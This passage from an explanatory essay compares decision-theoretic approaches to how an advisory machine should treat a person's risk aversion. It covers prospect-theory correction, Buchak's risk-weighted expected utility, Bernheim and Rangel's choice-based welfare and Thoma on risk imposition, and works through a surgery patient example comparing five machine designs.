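The agreement between the two methods shows only that prospect theory describes the answers well, not that weighting and loss aversion are mistakes. Lipman and colleagues explicitly decline to call loss aversion irrational. *Merely Means Paternalist* (2023) explains that the correction will tempt someone who wants to fix how people pursue their aims and already accepts expected utility as the right standard. Someone who rejects that standard has no reason to make the correction.

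Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, argues that the ideas of a "true preference" and a "bias" have no empirical basis. Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed correcting for bias when survey answers conflict, and Sugden still sees a use for the method there, because an economist has to combine the answers into one measure of welfare. Later researchers have used it to help individuals avoid supposed mistakes in their private choices, which is more ambitious and closer to what a personal assistant would do.

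Bleichrodt and colleagues also recommend the correction only when it is impossible to resolve the inconsistencies by talking with the person. A machine that can talk to the patient could try that first. It might also avoid needing the correction by asking her to choose between two risky treatments. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) compared five ways of asking 65 economics students about health, and found that prospect theory improved on expected utility when one option was certain, but not when both were risky.

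### When extra weight on bad outcomes is reasonable

In *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2012), the philosopher Lara Buchak rejects expected utility as the standard of rational choice, because it does not let a person care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as its worst outcome. Her alternative, *risk-weighted expected utility*, allows this. Ahmed stresses in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that, unlike prospect theory, it is a theory of rational choice.

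Number the outcomes from worst to best, $x_1$ to $x_n$. The value of a gamble is

$$\text{REU} = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(p_i + \dots + p_n)\,\big[u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\big]$$

The person starts with the worst outcome, since she is certain to get at least that. She then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function *r* of her chance of getting it. If $r(p) = p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r* is convex, as with $r(p) = p^2$, improvements she may not get count for less, so she is cautious. Squaring the probabilities is equivalent to valuing a gamble at the average of the worse result from two independent tries.

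One of Thoma's examples shows why this might be reasonable. A rescue coordinator can send a team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three and otherwise saves nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but a coordinator with $r(p) = p^2$ values it at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 and so saves the one. Diminishing utility cannot explain this choice if every life counts equally. Thoma considers the choice neither irrational nor immoral, and finds it even harder to fault if the chance of saving three is only 34%, which would still save slightly more than one person on average.

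With $r(p) = p^2$, Allais's choices also become consistent, provided the utility of 500 million francs is between 1.21 and 2.99 times that of 100 million. One reviewer of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* lists three possible responses to such choices: give up expected utility, call the choices irrational, or redescribe the outcomes. Buchak defends the first response.

For gains, this formula has the same form as CPT, with *r* in place of the weighting function. The two theories can therefore fit a person's choices equally well but imply different things about what a machine should do. Bleichrodt and colleagues would remove the weighting before giving advice. On Buchak's view, a person who knows the odds may still give extra weight to worse outcomes, and a machine should respect that. But Buchak's theory has no reference point, so it doesn't justify loss aversion. An engineer could accept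 the theory and still correct a patient whose answer changes when she thinks of the same outcome as a loss.

### Sequences of choices

Critics object that people who follow Buchak's theory can fail to carry out their own plans. Suppose the coordinator uses $r(p) = p^2$ and is waiting for a call. There is a 50% chance that the call will be a simple job that saves one person. Otherwise, the coordinator must choose between saving one person for certain and a 60% chance of saving three.

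Before the call, the plan to play safe scores 1, because it always saves one person. The plan to gamble has an 80% chance of saving at least one and a 30% chance of saving three, so it scores 0.8² × 1 + 0.3² × 2 = 0.82, and the coordinator plans to play safe. But if the difficult call comes, the gamble scores 0.6² × 3 = 1.08, and the coordinator prefers it. This cannot happen under expected utility, where outcomes that are no longer possible don't affect the comparison.

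Buchak replies that a person who foresees the problem can either choose the best plan among those she expects to carry out, or make a plan and stick to it. Both strategies have drawbacks. With the first, she may pay to remove an option from her future self, or decline free information that would change her mind, though Buchak accepts that declining it can be rational. With the second, she acts against her later preferences. An engineer who builds such a machine has to choose between the two strategies, because a machine that applies *r* afresh at each step will abandon plans that its user approved.

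Thoma (2019) raises a different problem in *Risk aversion and the long run*. If rational people judge whole courses of action, as many philosophers assume, Buchak's theory recommends nearly the same choices as expected utility. Consider the coordinator's original choice, with a 50% chance of saving three. A coordinator who settles two such cases at once still chooses the safe option in both, because the two gambles together score 1.88 and the safe options score 2. With three cases, the coordinator takes the gambles, which score 3.09 against 3. Good and bad luck tend to even out, so caution matters less as the number of cases grows. A defender of Buchak could let people consider choices one at a time, but Thoma argues that the theory then no longer describes a steady attitude to risk.

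This objection is most convincing for small, frequent and unrelated risks. It is weaker for the arthritis patient, who will have only one such operation and, if it is fatal, no later gains to offset the loss.

### Relying on choices that agree

The approaches described so far each need a theory of how a person makes choices. Economists who want to avoid paternalism usually infer a person's interests from her choices, and assume that her preferences are consistent, stable and independent of context (Thoma 2020). In 2007 and 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method that drops this assumption without replacing it with a theory of bias.

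One method for judging what is good for a person separates her options from *ancillary conditions*, such as the wording of a question or the order of a list, which can affect her choice but should not affect the judgement. It counts one option as better for her than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. When her choices conflict, the method does not rank the options.

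Suppose the patient requires a 90% chance of success when the doctor tells her how many people die in the operation, but only 80% when he tells her how many survive. She would refuse a 75% chance and accept a 95% chance under either description. Between 80% and 90%, her choice depends on the description. Bleichrodt and colleagues would use prospect theory to work out a single answer, but Bernheim and Rangel would leave her preference in that range undetermined.

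Bernheim and Rangel's method does not treat departures from expected utility as mistakes. If the patient required 90% however the doctor phrased the question, the method would accept that requirement, even if she reached it by overweighting a small risk of death. But it allows an analyst to set aside choices when independent evidence shows that a person misunderstood her options. If the patient had misread a 10% risk as 20%, for example, the machine could ignore that answer and ask again.

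The method provides the least information about the people who most need advice, because their choices depend most on framing. Its users must also decide what counts as framing. A doctor might see "10% die" and "90% survive" as the same information, but it is less clear whether a patient's previous state of health is part of the framing or part of what the patient cares about.

### One patient, five machines

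Suppose the patient can have a drug instead of the operation. The drug cures half of patients and leaves the rest as they were, while the operation still either cures or kills. The machine has to decide how high a risk of death from the operation to accept before it recommends the drug.

If the machine takes her original answer at face value, arthritis has a utility of 0.90 and the drug has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.95, so the machine accepts a risk of up to 5%. With the corrected utility of 0.65, the drug's expected utility falls to 0.825, and the machine accepts a risk of up to 17.5%.

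Under Buchak's theory with $r(p) = p^2$, her answer implies a utility of 0.9² = 0.81. The drug scores 0.81 + 0.5² × 0.19 = 0.858, and the operation scores the same when its chance of success is √0.858, or 92.6%. A fourth machine uses prospect theory both to interpret her answer and to choose, so it copies what she would do. The last machine follows Bernheim and Rangel and is given both of her answers, which differ.

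| How the machine treats her caution | Utility of arthritis | Highest risk of death accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Copies it, using prospect theory throughout | 0.65 | About 4% |
| Attributes it all to her values | 0.90 | 5% |
| Respects it as a risk function, $r(p) = p^2$ | 0.81 | 7.4% |
| Corrects it | 0.65 | 17.5% |
| Uses only choices that agree | Not estimated | Recommends the drug above 20%, otherwise leaves the choice to her |

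Above 20%, the last machine can recommend the drug because she would rather keep her arthritis than have the operation, and the drug cannot make her worse off.

The first and fourth machines use the same estimate of how bad arthritis is for her. They differ only in whether they use her decision model when they act, yet one accepts more than four times the risk of death the other does. Better data about her values would not reduce this difference. An engineer can also combine the approaches by accident. A machine that took the utility of 0.90 at face value and then planned with $r(p) = p^2$ would count her caution twice and accept a risk of only 3.8%.

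The correction is sensitive to the estimate of loss aversion. Across the estimates for the middle half of Lipman and colleagues' students, the highest accepted risk ranges from about 10% to 23%. That is a lot of uncertainty when a machine is overruling a patient about an operation that could kill her.

### Choosing for someone else

A machine may act for a person without information about her attitude to risk, and its choices may affect other people too. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma argues that the right attitude to risk depends on whom the machine represents. It could represent the individual who would otherwise have made the decision, such as the owner of a self-driving car, or those who control many machines at once, such as designers and regulators.

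A machine that represents an individual should treat risk as that person would on reflection. Reasonable people differ in how cautious they are, so Thoma suggests that such machines would need adjustable risk settings. One argument for this is that companies and governments should not impose a single view of risk when reasonable people disagree. Another is that users have to live with what their machines do and may feel responsible for it.

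When the machine cannot determine a user's attitude to risk, Thoma considers it attractive to default to the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable, because the machine should err on the side of caution with someone else's life. She credits Buchak with defending this default in 2017. Suppose arthritis is known to have a utility of 0.81 for the patient, and every risk function from $r(p) = p$ to $r(p) = p^3$ is reasonable. The machine would then accept a risk of death of at most 5.9%, compared with 9.5% if it were risk-neutral. Someone still has to decide how much caution is reasonable, and a patient who badly wants the operation may resent the default.

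### One decision or thousands

The case for caution looks weaker to someone setting a rule for many decisions. Thoma imagines a designer who must make the coordinator's original choice in 100 cases at once. Playing safe saves 100 people. Gambling saves 150 on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. Thoma concludes that playing safe here would be unreasonably cautious. Buchak's formula supports this: with $r(p) = p^2$, the 100 gambles together score about 142, compared with 100 for playing safe.

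Thoma's second example is a self-driving car that approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Thoma expects many drivers to stay in their lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, staying would kill 300 people on average. Changing lanes would kill 200 on average, with about a 0.7% chance of more than 250 deaths.

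Risk aversion may not fully explain why drivers would stay in the lane. With $r(p) = p^2$, both small risks count almost double, so changing lanes still scores better, even in a single case. A driver would need a much stronger aversion to the worst outcome to stay. Some may instead feel that steering into a collision is worse than failing to avoid one, a motive that Thoma's example is meant to exclude.

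The designer's argument depends on the risks being independent, as Thoma specifies. If a shared software fault made all 100 rescues succeed or fail together, gambling would give an even chance of saving 300 people or nobody. Under $r(p) = p^2$ that gamble scores 75, so playing safe would once again be better. A regulator therefore has to know how closely the machines' failures are linked before using the number of machines as an argument for risk neutrality.

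It also matters who bears the risk. In the rescue example, the machine chooses among strangers, and the gamble saves more of them. A hospital that applied a risk-neutral rule to thousands of arthritis patients could also achieve a better total outcome, but a patient who died in the operation would gain nothing from the others' cures. Thoma sets aside how to share risks fairly, but accepts that a cautious individual would not endorse a risk-neutral choice that a designer made for her. The other machines' choices do not change her odds, so this is not a coordination problem that everyone would want a regulator to solve.

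Whether a machine adopts a person's risk aversion or corrects for it, someone is left responsible for choices that make sense only from another point of view. Thoma thinks it would be unfair to blame designers for the extra deaths if their cars were cautious because users wanted them to be. It would be equally unfair to blame a user whose risk-neutral machine gambled and saved nobody, if she would have chosen to save one person for certain.
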